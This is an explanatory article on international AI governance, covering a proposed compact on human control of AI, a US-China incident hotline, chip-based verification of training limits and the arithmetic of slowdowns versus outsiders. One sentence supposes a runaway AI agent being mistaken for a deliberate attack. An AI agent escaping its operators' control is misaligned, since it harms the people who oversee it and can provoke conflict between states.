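Governments can make agreements with one another without an antitrust waiver, but no court can force a superpower to keep them. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. The proposal doesn't include a limit on the pace of development, which should make the compact easier to sign but means it would restrain a race only indirectly.

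The White House announced in September that the United States and China would set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a smaller step that Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It doesn't require either side to slow down, so neither gains much by cheating.

Agreement on pace looks much further off. President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China has some grounds for that view, because the plan combines cooperation on safety with limits on China's access to advanced chips.

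### Checking compliance through chips

A government could hide a training program more easily than a missile, but it would have trouble training a very large model without thousands of specialised chips. The supply of these chips is unusually concentrated. Felstead notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near-monopoly on advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML on the machines that print their finest patterns. Countries could use this to build a system of checks in several steps:

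1. Manufacturers record each advanced chip and its buyer.
2. Inspectors visit large data centres to confirm that the chips are there. Satellite images and electricity use help them find undeclared sites.
3. Chips or data centres keep tamper-resistant records of large computations, including occasional snapshots of the model in training.
4. Inspectors repeat a small part of the training to check that it produces the next snapshot.

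The last step would let a country prove what it was training without handing over the whole model, although it would still have to reveal some information to the inspectors.

Such a system wouldn't need to find every chip. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 operations and a country hid 5,000 chips, each carrying out 10^15 operations a second. A banned run would take more than seven months on those chips, compared with about 12 days on 100,000 chips. That would give inspectors time to find the site and the other signatories time to respond.

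The method becomes weaker as developers learn to train capable models with less computation, because a dangerous model might then be trained without exceeding the limit. It also does little to control improvements made after the main training run. China is developing its own chip industry, partly because of American export controls, and those chips wouldn't appear in foreign manufacturers' records unless China agreed to add them. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might eventually help monitor agreements, but each side would first have to trust the monitoring system.

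A treaty without verification can make the side that complies less safe. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years after joining it.

### Does slowing down help whoever doesn't sign?

The most common objection to any agreement is that it gives the lead to those outside it. Suppose the signatories are eight months ahead of an outsider and halve their speed. The outsider catches up after 16 months, by which time the signatories have made eight months' worth of progress and gained eight extra months for safety work. If they had stopped completely, the outsider would have caught up in eight months, and they would again have gained eight. However much they slow down, they can't gain more time than their lead unless the outsider slows down too.

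This is a problem for Amodei, who hopes for "an extra year or two". A slowdown among American companies could provide that only if they were at least a year ahead of every serious outsider. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and therefore wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against the theft and copying of models. These measures could lengthen the lead, but they also make it harder to persuade China to sign an agreement.

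One reply is that outsiders' progress depends partly on the leaders. Some learn from the leaders' published research, steal from them, or train on their models' answers. If the leaders slow down, these outsiders have less to copy, so the lead lasts longer than calculated. Slowing down has less of this effect on a rival with strong researchers and plenty of chips of its own.

Signatories can also protect themselves with an exit clause. In the same example, they could agree to return to full speed once the outsider came within two months of them. They would reach that point after a year, having gained six months. The clause depends on a good estimate of the outsider's progress, and a company eager to resume would be tempted to exaggerate that progress.

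Rendall and colleagues question whether racing is the safer alternative. They see dangers in any race between the superpowers, and add that spies might quickly erase a lead. They recommend that the United States improve safety on its own and together with China. Their case is strongest for steps that would barely slow development, such as sharing incident reports or securing models against theft. To pause alone for a long time, either side would need much more confidence about what the other was doing.
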